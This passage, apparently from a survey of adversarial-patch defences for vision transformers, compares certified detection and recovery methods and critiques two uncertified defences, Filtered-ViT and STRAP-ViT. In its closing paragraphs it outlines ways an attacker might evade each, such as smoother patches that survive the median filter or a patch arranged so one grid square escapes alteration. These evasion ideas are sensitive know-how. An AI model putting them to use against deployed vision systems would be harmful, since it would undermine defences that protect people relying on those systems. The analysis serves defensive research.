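The detection methods certify more images because their proof only requires the network to give the right class with any single region hidden, whereas PatchCleanser's proof requires it with any two regions hidden. But they give users fewer answers on ordinary images. ViP's clean accuracy is only slightly lower for detection than for recovery (74.6% versus 75.8%), while that of PATCHCURE with strips drops from 78.3% for recovery to 64.7% for detection.

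The underlying networks and their training differ, so gaps of a few points mean little. Still, the best recovery results come from networks with full global attention, for which a 32×32 patch is guaranteed to fail on about three fifths of ImageNet images. Lovisotto and colleagues fooled an undefended ViT-B on almost every image with a patch a quarter of that area.

### Recent defences without proofs

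Other defences try to weaken a patch without proving that they succeed. Their accuracies are measured under particular attacks, and a stronger attack could lower them. They shouldn't be ranked against certified accuracies, which are guaranteed for any attack within the stated limits.

*Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) adds a filter in front of a transformer that votes over parts of the image. The filter replaces each pixel with a weighted median of its neighbourhood, using windows of 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 pixels. The median gives more weight to pixels that are close by, similar in colour or in a region that receives much attention. The filter then combines the three results, favouring the one that best matches the surrounding pixels.

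Khanal and colleagues used the attack by Karmon and colleagues to place one to four patches in the corners of the image, with patch sizes of 1% to 4%. They report an accuracy of 79.8% on clean images and 46.3% under four patches of 1% each. Testing several patches is important because most certified results assume only one.

The filter can disturb fine patterns, but it can't replace a whole patch with its surroundings. A patch covering 1% of a 224×224 image is about 22 pixels wide. Even the largest window fits entirely inside the patch when centred on any of the patch's central 16×16 pixels, so the median there comes only from the patch. An attacker could optimise a smoother pattern that survives the filter. The attention term may also help the attacker, because a patch that attracts attention gains weight in the median.

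The filter could also undermine the proof that voting normally provides. With fixed windows, a patch's effect can spread by at most three pixels on each side, so the defender could allow for this by assuming a slightly larger patch. But if the attention map depends on the whole image, a patch can alter filtered pixels anywhere and so affect any vote.

STRAP-ViT (Chattopadhyay et al., 2026) turns the entries of each token into a probability distribution and measures how far it differs from a reference computed on clean images. It then alters the two, four or eight tokens that differ most, about 1%, 2% or 4% of the total, before the first attention layer. The changes, combined and ordered at random, limit extreme entries, shrink the token or pass it through a softmax.

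The threat model covers patches of up to about 5% of the image. Chattopadhyay and colleagues alter enough tokens to cover at least half of the patch, which they found sufficient against the attacks they studied. They also argue that the random changes make it very difficult to adapt a patch to the defence.

That randomness protects only the tokens the method selects. A 48×48 patch (4.6% of the image) that lines up with the grid fills nine squares, so altering eight tokens leaves one untouched. An attacker could fill eight squares with conspicuous patterns and try to optimise the ninth to look ordinary while still drawing attention, though it is uncertain whether one square can do both.
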